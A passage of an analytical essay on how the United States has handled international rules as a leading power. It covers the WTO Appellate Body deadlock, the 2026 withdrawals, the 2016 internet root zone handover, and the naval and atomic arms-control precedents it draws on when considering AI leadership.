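The system began to hurt the United States over anti-dumping duties, a part of trade policy that Congress guarded closely. American law lets the government put these extra duties on goods that a foreign company sells more cheaply in the United States than at home. Japan and South Korea had wanted the WTO to restrict the duties, while Congress had wanted to keep them.

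The longest dispute was over a method of calculating dumping called zeroing. Suppose a company charges $100 for a machine at home and sells two in the United States, one for $90 and one for $110. Its average US price is also $100, so on average it has not dumped anything. With zeroing, officials count the $10 shortfall on the first machine but treat the $10 excess on the second as zero. They find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and can charge a duty of 5 per cent.

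Economists mostly dislike zeroing, and it does seem to bias the calculation, but the agreement neither allowed nor banned it. Bown and Keynes say negotiators left the text vague on purpose because they could not agree. The negotiators also added Article 17.6 to tell WTO judges to defer to national investigators. The Appellate Body nevertheless ruled against zeroing repeatedly, so in the American view the judges had given Japan and others something they had failed to get in negotiations.

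The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade for the president, made many other complaints in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). It said the judges overran their 90-day deadline, reviewed facts when they had authority only over law, and expected lower panels to follow their earlier decisions. It also said their narrow reading of the term "public body" had made it harder to put duties on Chinese goods subsidised by state-owned companies. USTR thought it illegitimate for "three individuals sitting in Geneva" to impose a rule that Congress had never approved.

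Hart and Murrill (2021) set out the judges' defence in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a study for Congress. The judges had a heavy workload and few staff, and they had to decide cases even when the text was ambiguous. Some other members shared some of the American concerns. USTR overstated its case when it wrote that members had agreed no substantive new rules since 1995, because they had agreed on customs procedures in 2013.

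Still, some of the complaints were sound. In 2023 the law professor Robert Howse, a critic of what Trump did, wrote in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Appellate Body had ignored the deference that Article 17.6 required. The United States also had little chance of getting a bad ruling corrected. A legislature can rewrite a statute that a national court has misread, but WTO members need a three-quarters majority to overrule an interpretation, and they have never done so. This made the commitment much heavier than Congress probably expected in 1994.

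### How one member emptied the court

Barack Obama's administration began by objecting to individual judges on the Appellate Body. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American, and in 2016 it blocked one for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing "abstract discussions" in his rulings. Members later filled his seat with American consent. Trump's administration then refused every appointment. On 11 December 2019, with only one judge left, the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals. The last judge's term ended in 2020, and Joe Biden's administration continued to refuse appointments.

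Other members tried to meet the complaints. In late 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that restated the 90-day deadline, barred the judges from reviewing facts and denied that their rulings were binding precedent. The United States rejected it. Its ambassador argued that the judges had ignored the same rules before, and that repeating them would achieve nothing until members understood why. This is a fair point, but the United States never proposed a version it would accept. In July 2023 it circulated a paper on reforming the system that contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

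### Appeals that nobody can hear

Countries can still bring cases, and panels still rule on them. But the loser can appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and then the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* gives a WTO count of 32 such rulings by April 2025. Eleven came from complaints against the United States and two from complaints it had brought, so on this measure it has gained more than it has lost. But it did lose the benefit of a 2023 panel ruling that China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods broke the rules, because China appealed that ruling into the void.

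On 24 February 2026, the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body for the 95th time, leaving it without members. At the same meeting, it appealed to that body after losing a case that China had brought over American tax credits for clean energy (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. It had 34 signatories in March 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). If the EU's 27 countries are counted separately, that is 61 of the WTO's 166 members. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, when its government saw "no immediate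 prospect" of a settlement, according to the IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). India and South Korea have not joined.

The arrangement covered 59.5 per cent of world trade in October 2025, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). That probably includes its members' trade with the United States, which the arrangement can't protect. Arbitrators have also issued few decisions under it. In a dispute over frozen chips between Colombia and the EU, they applied Article 17.6 and gave national investigators the greater deference that the United States had been asking for. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute with China about patent lawsuits.

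Some governments have also prepared to retaliate without a final ruling. In 2021, the EU authorized itself to retaliate against a country that refuses arbitration and instead appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022.

The dispute was no closer to an end in late 2026. On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing appeal judges, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again and referred to a list of 56 rulings from 2000 to 2019 in which it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States had imposed them under Section 301, a law whose use was supposed to be limited by binding WTO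 rulings. The United States objected to the panel, which could only delay it, but it could also block any ruling by appealing it while there were no judges to hear the appeal.

According to Trade β Blog, WTO members have hardly converged after more than four years of formal reform talks. They disagree even about what needs reforming. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years.

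### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. In July he announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, for the third time. A longer list followed on 7 January 2026. The official text, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 inside it, although a headline from IISD, a research institute, gave 65. The list does not include the three decisions of 2025, so the total by then was at least 69.

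The withdrawals differ in importance and legal effect, which the number alone does not show. The most important is from the UN climate convention, the treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN Population Fund, UN Women, the UN's trade and development agency and the International Law Commission. Other entries are more specialized, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories. Several UN entries are offices or departments that a country cannot leave because it never joined them separately. The order defines withdrawal from these as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

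The White House said many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" (quoted in JURIST, *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*, 2026). Some of the American impatience is understandable, since the UN has many small bodies with overlapping tasks, and its own secretary-general started a review in 2025 to cut duplication. But a wish to save money does not explain the choice of bodies very well, since many of them cost the United States almost nothing.

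The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto, and in the IMF and the World Bank, where it has the most votes. It also stayed in the WTO, where it can block most decisions. Most of the bodies it left gave it no special rights, which suggests that the privileges leading states write into institutions help keep those states in them.

The harm so far has fallen largely on others. The WHO had to cut staff and programmes, and the United States left it in January 2026 with about $260 million of dues unpaid. The other members still adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in May 2025, by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

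### Leaving compared with blocking

When a state leaves an institution openly, everyone else gets some advantages. The state usually gives notice, people can see who is responsible, and the state can no longer vote. The WHO's members could finish their pandemic agreement partly because the United States was not there to stop them.

At the WTO, 132 members cannot fill one vacancy on its court while the United States blocks appointments. The United States still benefits from other members' tariff promises and takes part in every decision. Blocking also caused its government almost no trouble in domestic politics. A president who wanted to leave the WTO would have had to face exporters who feared losing foreign markets, but he could disable its court by having an ambassador say no about once a month. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) summarises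 the WTO's explanation as members having "failed to agree on replacements", which helps hide the blocking by making it sound like a general quarrel.

The other WTO members are partly responsible. Most want to keep making decisions by consensus, since each may need a veto one day, and they have not tried to outvote the United States. They could not easily expel it either, because the WTO's charter has no provision for doing so.

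In principle, blocking judges' appointments is easier to undo than leaving a treaty. A president could stop objecting at any time, although members would then have to agree on seven judges. A president who wants to rejoin a treaty may face a dispute over whether the Senate must vote again.

A member can also use threats to stop others from making a rule. In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, was about to approve a charge on ships' emissions. The United States threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs and sanctions, and members postponed the vote for a year. One delegate said the Americans were "behaving like gangsters", as Walt (2026) recounts in *The Predatory Hegemon*.

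### Walt on the predatory hegemon

Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, calls a dominant state a "predatory hegemon" if it tries to gain more than its partner from every dealing, with allies as well as rivals. Such a state would take a deal worth 3 to itself and −2 to its partner over one worth 5 to itself and 8 to its partner. A benign hegemon would take the second deal, because it expects to be safer and richer when its partners do well. Walt thinks the United States was broadly benign towards its close allies in the Cold War, became careless after it, and turned predatory in Trump's second term.

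He counts Nixon's decision in 1971 as hardball by a benign hegemon. At the time it may have looked similar to what Trump did in 2025. Nixon also put a sudden tariff on allies, without consulting them, to force concessions. But Nixon dropped the tariff after four months, in return for an agreement that ten countries had negotiated together. Trump has preferred to deal with countries separately and has kept making new demands. Japan and South Korea got lower tariffs by promising to invest in the United States, and the EU accepted a one-sided trade deal, partly to keep American support for Ukraine.

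Walt argues that this approach will defeat itself. A country that must bargain separately with nearly 200 others will write hasty agreements and fail to check whether anyone keeps them. China, for example, never bought all the American goods it had promised to buy in 2020. Threats to withdraw protection lose their force if the United States never carries them out, and once it withdraws protection, it can no longer use the threat. Meanwhile, its partners are seeking more trade with other countries. Canada wants to double its exports to countries other than the United States within ten years, and the EU has signed trade deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur.

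Walt's account of how the United States behaves is more convincing than his forecast. He also expected other states to resist George W. Bush, but Brooks and Wohlforth found little sign that they had. He has a better case now, because China buys almost as much from abroad as the United States does and can offer other countries a real alternative. But he does not expect a large coalition against the United States, and most of the losses he describes are still to come. The United States is already winning concessions, even if some of the promised investment never arrives. A government that cares mainly about the next few years might therefore find little reason in his article to change course.

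### Whether the rules outlast the leader

Several scholars think the institutions will cope. In *The World Trade Organization After Trump*, Howse (2026) notes that the GATT and the IMF survived 1971, and that the GATT had survived an American threat to leave in the 1950s. He argues that the trading system has always accommodated power, so a gap between its ideals and its practice is not new. He had found earlier that WTO panels still followed the Appellate Body's old rulings, even though Trump's supporters had hoped to be rid of those rulings.

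Other evidence supports his view. The WTO's director-general said in 2025 that 72 per cent of world trade still took place on the WTO's standard non-discriminatory terms, down from about 80 per cent. But governments use the dispute system less than they did, bringing 13 new cases in 2025 compared with an average of about 23 a year between 1995 and 2016. They may have had fewer disputes, but in a year of large new tariffs it is more likely that many saw no point in bringing a case.

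Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, expect overlapping regional orders with weaker universal institutions at the centre, and think this will become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. The MPIA fits their description well. Its members have kept binding rulings among themselves, but they cannot apply them to the United States. A weaker state that joined the WTO mainly to restrain its strongest member may therefore have lost the protection it needed.

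### How Ikenberry changed his view

Ikenberry had argued that a leading democracy would keep the rules because they served its long-term interests. After Trump's election in 2016, he had to explain a president who wanted to dismantle them. He wrote in 2017 that a hostile revisionist power had arrived, "but it sits in the Oval Office". In 2018 he traced the trouble to the end of the Cold War. The postwar order had begun as a bargain among a fairly small group of democracies that also protected their own workers. When it spread to most of the world, its members had less in common, and many voters in rich countries stopped believing that it protected them. He still expected the order to survive, because many states had a stake in its many institutions.

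In a February 2026 interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry said that the order's collapse had become more likely and that the administration was actively trying to undermine it. He still called the institutions "very hard to kill". He thinks NATO will survive because the president needs congressional approval to leave it, although a president might contest that law. He expects countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea to keep other bodies going until a later American government returns to them.

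His bigger worry is trust. Other states have seen American voters choose Trump twice, so they will doubt even sincere promises from the next president. This changes his theory more than he says. In *After Victory*, he argued that democracy made a leader's commitments believable. Now he says that a polarised democracy struggles to make believable commitments, because one of its two parties may reject them after the next election. His theory now seems to require a democracy whose main parties both want to keep the bargain, which is much harder for other states to count on.

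The timing also counts against his argument. A leading state that expects to decline should hold on to its rules, and the American share of the world economy has fallen far since 1945. One explanation is that Trump does not expect decline. Walt says Trump believes that American leverage is "enormous and enduring". Another is that the rules no longer favour the United States over its main rival. The Soviet Union never joined the IMF or the GATT, while China joined the WTO in 2001 and grew rich as a member. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told senators in January 2025 that others were using the old order against the United States.

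Rubio's complaint is partly justified in trade, where the WTO's rules have done little about Chinese subsidies. It makes less sense as a reason to close the court, since China can now ignore rulings too, and it hardly explains leaving the WHO. But it does point to a motive that Ikenberry's theory leaves out. Lasting rules will protect whoever is strongest later, so a leader may not want to lock in rules that will mostly help its successor.

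Ikenberry wants Congress to take back control of tariffs and security commitments so that one president can do less damage. A president could veto such a law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

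## The end of American stewardship of the internet root zone in 2016

In 2016, the Obama administration gave up a power over the internet that no other government had, in the same year that it blocked a second term for a WTO judge. Until then, any change to the internet's central address list needed approval from the US Commerce Department. The United States had said in 1998 that it would give up this control, but kept it for another eighteen years. No treaty required it to do so, and no foreign state could have forced it to, so the case is a fair test of whether a leading state will give up power for the reasons Ikenberry describes.

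### The root zone and the IANA functions

The domain name system translates the names people prefer, such as gao.gov, into the numbers computers use to find one another on the internet. It reads each name starting from the right-hand end. When someone types gao.gov into a browser, their internet provider's computer may first query a root server for the location of the .gov directory. That directory then points towards gao.gov.

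The root zone is the file that root servers use to answer such questions. It lists every ending, or top-level domain, and the computers that hold the directory for each. In 2016 it listed more than 1,400 endings, according to GAO's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office. If someone deleted .ca from the file, Canadian computers would keep running, but before long most people could not reach them by name.

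Keeping this file is one of the IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The others are giving blocks of internet numbers to five regional registries and recording the codes that programs use to exchange data. Although no law requires it, network operators use these lists because everyone else does, which is an example of increasing returns.

### Who could change the file before 2016

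Three organisations handled each change to the root zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body in California, received and processed requests. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, authorised each change. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, then edited the root zone file and distributed it to the root servers.

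If the managers of France's .fr wanted to replace one of their computers, they told ICANN, which checked the request and sent it to NTIA. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedure and told Verisign to go ahead. NTIA (2014) described its part as "clerical and administrative". It received 47 requests to change the root zone file in November 2014 and answered each within a day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* says that NTIA never refused one.

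Still, Verisign could not change the root zone file without NTIA's permission. A reader commenting on CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* pointed out that NTIA could also have ignored ICANN and sent Verisign its own instructions, and that Congress or a president could have ordered NTIA to do so. Other governments worried more about this possibility than about anything NTIA had done.

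### A promise the United States put off

The Defense Department had paid for the network that the internet grew from, and American contractors ran its address lists. In 1998 Bill Clinton's administration decided to hand the job to a private body, which became ICANN. The government planned to phase out its role by 30 September 2000, according to Internet News' *U.S. to Hand Domain System Reins Over to Private Body*.

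The Commerce Department wanted internet users to elect some of ICANN's directors. When ICANN finally held an election, several of its critics won seats, and it later abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN in its early years to run the address lists without supervision, which gave the US government a respectable reason to keep overseeing it. This account comes from Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the arguments over ICANN and favoured the handover, in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*.

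By 2005 the U.S. government had stopped promising to give up stewardship of the root zone. Michael Gallagher, a Commerce Department official, said it would keep its veto, Internet News reported in *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS*. In 2008 NTIA told ICANN that it had no plans even to discuss a change, according to CircleID, an internet industry site.

Other governments objected to American stewardship throughout. The United States said that no government should control internet addresses, although it already did so itself. It wanted them in the hands of a "multistakeholder" body, in which companies, engineers, campaigners and governments all take part. At a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Dubai in December 2012, some governments tried to bring internet names and numbers under state control. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, replied that such questions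 "can only be legitimately handled through multi-stakeholder organizations", in remarks circulated by Corwin (2012), in *State Dept WCIT Briefing/ITR Signatories*. Pepper and Sharp, of the network equipment company Cisco, counted 89 countries that signed the resulting treaty, including Russia, China and Brazil, and 55 that did not, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe.

Mueller thinks the Dubai conference convinced American officials that they could defend the multistakeholder idea only by leaving ICANN alone. Then in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, began to reveal how extensively the United States spied on internet traffic. The revelations made any special American role harder to defend, although the spying did not depend on the root zone. That October the internet's main technical organisations, including ICANN, called for all governments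 to take part on an equal footing.

### NTIA's conditions

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role and asked ICANN to organise a plan. The plan had to have broad support and satisfy four principles:

- It had to support the multistakeholder model.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of the organisations that relied on the IANA functions.
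- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. UN officials nevertheless welcomed the announcement as a step towards the multilateral control they had long wanted, according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014). The ITU's secretary-general also welcomed it.

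The organisations responsible for numbers and technical codes agreed on their parts of the plan by January 2015. They already had contracts or working agreements with ICANN and mostly wanted to continue them. The part covering domain names took longer, because ICANN did that work itself under NTIA's supervision, and someone else would now have to supervise ICANN. A group of 19 members and 115 other participants argued over whether to create a separate overseer or reform ICANN from within. Mueller credits NTIA for insisting on reform before giving up its role. ICANN's board sent the finished plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016, and NTIA approved it in June.

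### Opposition in Congress and the courts

Congress had twice forbidden NTIA to spend money on giving up its role. The second ban covered the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2016 and explicitly did not extend to the following year. NTIA's contract with ICANN was due to expire on the same day as the ban.

Senator Ted Cruz tried to renew the ban in a spending bill needed to avoid a government shutdown, arguing that the Obama administration was giving the internet to Russia and China. Donald Trump's presidential campaign supported him (Taipei Times, 2016), although administrations of both parties had backed the handover. The attempt failed. ICANN was partly lucky, because opponents needed a new law to stop the handover, while the government only had to let a contract expire.

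Some members of Congress also argued that the root zone was government property, which the Constitution lets only Congress give away. GAO thought it unlikely that the root zone was property, since nobody seemed to have an exclusive right to a public list. But it wrote that the United States would be surrendering a role it had played in some form for nearly fifty years.

On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handover. According to Courthouse News, they said that without American supervision ICANN could shut down .gov. Two days later Judge George Hanks ruled against them. In his written order, as summarised in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (Murphy, 2016), he called the predicted harms speculation. He also noted that any harm ICANN had already done had happened under the supervision the states wanted to keep. The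 states dropped the case on 14 October, according to DomainMondo's *IANA Transition* (2016).

The contract expired on 1 October 2016. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016) records that on 20 October the agency stopped requiring Verisign to get its approval, and that Verisign's new contract with ICANN took effect four days later. ICANN and Verisign had already tested the system without NTIA for 90 days, and internet users noticed no change.

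### Who supervises ICANN now

An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, now carries out the IANA functions. ICANN has taken over NTIA's supervisory role for names. A committee of the affiliate's customers monitors its work, and periodic reviews can lead to moving the job elsewhere. ICANN also hires Verisign to maintain the root zone, and ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* says the ICANN community could require a change of contractor after three years. ICANN and Verisign have since renewed the agreement for another eight years, according to CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*.

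The Empowered Community, a legal body through which the groups that take part in ICANN can act together, supervises ICANN itself. It can dismiss one director or the whole board, and reject budgets and changes to the ordinary bylaws. Changes to the most important bylaws need its approval. It can also inspect ICANN's accounts and start an independent review whose result binds the board. These powers are much stronger than any that users had before, when they could often comment on ICANN's decisions but had few ways to overrule them. NTIA's contract had not given the agency such powers either.

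Governments advise ICANN through a committee. If they all agree on a piece of advice, ICANN's board needs a 60 per cent vote to reject it. But a formal objection from a single government prevents full agreement, so either the United States or Russia can stop other governments from using this rule. Governments also take no part when the Empowered Community decides whether to challenge a board decision based on their advice.

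### What the US government kept

ICANN remained a Californian corporation, so it is still subject to American courts and sanctions law. An American court had already decided whether another country's domain could be seized. In 2014, Americans who had won damages against Iran for supporting terrorism tried to seize its .ir domain through ICANN. An appeals court refused in August 2016 because of the harm to other people.

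The government also protected the domains it uses itself. In June 2016 ICANN's chief executive confirmed in *U.S. Government Administered Top Level Domains* (Marby, 2016) that ICANN would not reassign .gov, .mil, .edu or .us without NTIA's written approval. He added that any future operator would have to make the same commitment. Schaefer and Rosenzweig (2016) complained in *Government Blesses ICANN Transition* that an exchange of letters was not a binding contract.

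The United States kept several other advantages. NASA, the Defense Department and the Army each still run one of the thirteen root servers. The Commerce Department also kept an agreement with Verisign about .com. The department loosened the limits on .com prices in 2018 but still oversees a few functions, according to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*.

### How much the United States gave up

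Supporters of the handover described a motive very close to Ikenberry's, in which a state limits itself to preserve an order that favours it. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that the United States was opposing government control of the internet while exercising it, and that this contradiction helped the states that wanted the UN to take over. In their view, the United States could give up control to protect an arrangement that suited American companies, kept rival governments out and would be hard to replace later.

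The United States may also have had little power to limit. In June 2016, NTIA told Senator Marco Rubio that its contract gave it no authority over ICANN's daily operations (NTIA 2016). NTIA was trying to calm Congress, so it had reason to play down its role. But the veto would have been hard to use. If the United States had ordered Verisign to delete .ir, root server operators abroad could have kept the old file, and foreign networks could have switched to their copies. The internet might have split, with American companies among the main losers. Unlike photographing other countries by satellite, running the root zone requires the cooperation of people the leading state does not control.

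The supporters seem right about why the government acted, and the sceptics about how much it gave up. The veto was more useful to other states as a grievance than to the United States as a means of coercion. Giving it up therefore served American interests, but it is weak evidence that a leader would give up a power it expected to use. The government also accepted no new limit on its spying, which had angered other states far more than NTIA's administrative role.

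It is hard to tell what the United States received in return. The handover removed an argument that had embarrassed it, but did not end Russian and Chinese support for a larger role for governments. In September 2022 ITU members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so the handover may have had very little to do with the result.

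The history before 2014 is discouraging for states that rely on a leader's promises. The United States missed its own deadline by sixteen years and openly dropped the plan for part of that time. It acted only once its control had become a diplomatic burden. If it had delayed a few months longer, the decision would have passed to a president whose campaign had opposed the transition.

The handover did, however, give other states a firmer assurance than a promise. A US president can leave many treaties by giving notice, but cannot reverse the handover that way. To restore the old arrangement, the US government would have to persuade ICANN to sign a new contract or find a legal way to force it to. Because ICANN is based in California, the second option is more realistic than many foreign governments would like.

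### Ukraine's request in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN for "strict sanctions" against Russia in the domain name system (Fedorov 2022). Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains and the associated security certificates, according to TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet*.

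ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* reported that Göran Marby, still ICANN's chief executive, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority". He explained that ICANN mainly checked requests from the authorised people in each country, and that agreed policies did not let it disconnect country domains on its own. The European registry for internet numbers also said it would stay neutral, according to Internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022).

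The refusal shows that ICANN would not take sides even against a state that most Western governments were punishing, but not that it could resist the United States, which had not asked for the disconnection. In April 2022 the US Treasury exempted many internet communications services from its sanctions on Russia, so ICANN's neutrality was consistent with American policy.

### The argument over root servers in 2026

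A dispute about root servers has revived the question of American control. There has never been a formal procedure for appointing or removing the organisations that run the servers. In February 2026, after six years of work, a group of operators and other ICANN participants agreed on a plan for a council that could do both.

Michael Palage, a lawyer who has worked on ICANN matters for more than 25 years, attacked the plan in the CircleID article *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*. He warned that a body under a Californian corporation might remove the American military as an operator, and that President Trump might respond with an executive order "seeking to reclaim the IANA function". Mueller replied in the comments that root servers belong to a global system, and that treating them as American infrastructure would encourage China, India and Russia to demand their own.

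The plan gives Palage's fear little support. Operators would have 12 of the council's 24 votes, according to Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. Three of the twelve operators are American government agencies. In October 2026 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior internet engineers, objected that the council could not hold operators to account. It asked for more seats for other groups and an independent appeals body. ICANN's board was still considering the plan later that month.

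## Four earlier technology leads and the rules offered or refused

The United States gave up its role in the root zone long after engineers had settled how the internet worked. A state that leads in AI may have to decide about rules while the technology is still new and nobody knows how long its lead will last. The United States has faced that kind of choice over battleships, atomic bombs, communications satellites and deep-sea mining.

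### Battleships, 1921 to 1936

The United States came out of the First World War with the money and shipyards to build the world's largest navy. In 1921 it had fifteen battleships and battlecruisers under construction. Britain was deep in debt, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. The American lead was more industrial than technological, since all three countries knew how to build a modern battleship.

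How long the lead would last depended on Congress, which had to pay for the ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes opposition in Congress and across the country to continuing the wartime build-up. Senator William Borah, who had also fought against American membership of the League of Nations, led the opposition in Congress.

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 with an offer to limit naval forces. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he proposed that the powers build no battleships or battlecruisers for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The United States would scrap 30 ships, including the 15 it was building.

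Japan wanted 10:7. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for less, so Hughes held out for 10:6. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on most of their western Pacific islands, which would make it harder for them to fight near Japan. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. He was probably right to accept, because in an unrestricted race the United States could have outbuilt Japan by much more than 10 to 6.

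The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1. The treaty put a real limit on the leading state's main weapon and also bound the rivals the United States thought it might have to fight. But Congress might never have paid for some of the ships Hughes gave up.

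Navies could count one another's battleships without inspectors, but smaller warships caused more trouble. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed in building cruisers instead of battleships, and Italy and Japan built some well over that limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the total tonnage of smaller warships for the three largest navies.

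Japan, not the leading state, ended the arrangement. Many of its naval officers had always resented the ratio, and they gained influence in the early 1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Like the weaker side in the earlier timing example, it thought it could now do better alone. It was proved wrong in July 1940, when Congress authorised an increase of about 70 per cent in the American fleet, which Japan could not match.

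### The atomic bomb, 1946 to 1949

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials disagreed about how long that would last. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts the dispute. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, usually estimated twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

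Groves was so confident partly because the United States and its partners were secretly buying up uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 per cent of the world's output, but he underestimated how much high-grade ore the Soviet Union could get. Secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from challenging him properly, and President Truman believed him. The public was more sceptical. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought their country could not keep it for long.

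The two estimates went with different policies. Bush and Conant wanted to share scientific information and set up international inspections because they feared that secrecy would start an arms race. Groves told Congress that there must be either an enforceable world ban or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies.

In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, produced the most detailed plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of it. The group thought inspections alone would not work, so an international authority would own all uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would be left helpless if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a series of stages. According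 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. It also relied on an additive that was supposed to make reactor fuel useless for bombs, but the additive proved impractical.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN, largely because Congress liked him. In June 1946, Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He kept much of the earlier plan but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then stopped after giving up very little.

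The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with an equally one-sided plan. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

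### Whether the American offer was sincere

A study introduced in the early 1970s by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control, while some historians think Baruch designed it as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the people involved had different motives. Those who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan thought it could work. Baruch and his advisers would accept a deal on their own terms but were content without one, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Truman was interested at first but gave up in mid-1946 as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

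A more generous offer would probably have failed too. By August 1945 Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's early death or much less conflict over Europe, could have produced an agreement. The Soviet refusal therefore does not prove that the American offer was a trick, but even a sincere offer would not have proved that the United States, as the technology leader, could be bound.

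The order of the steps was a problem even if both sides were sincere. If the Soviet Union opened its sites to inspection first, the Americans would learn which ones to bomb. If the United States gave up its weapons first, it would lose its monopoly with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union had stopped trying to build its own. Two states with similar arsenals can disarm in equal steps, for example by destroying ten weapons each at a time, but only the United States had nuclear weapons.

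The American lead was also smaller than most people thought. One military plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven, and few officials knew this. A leader may therefore resist inspection to hide how weak its position is, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is hiding weakness or something dangerous.

### Communications satellites, 1964 to 1973

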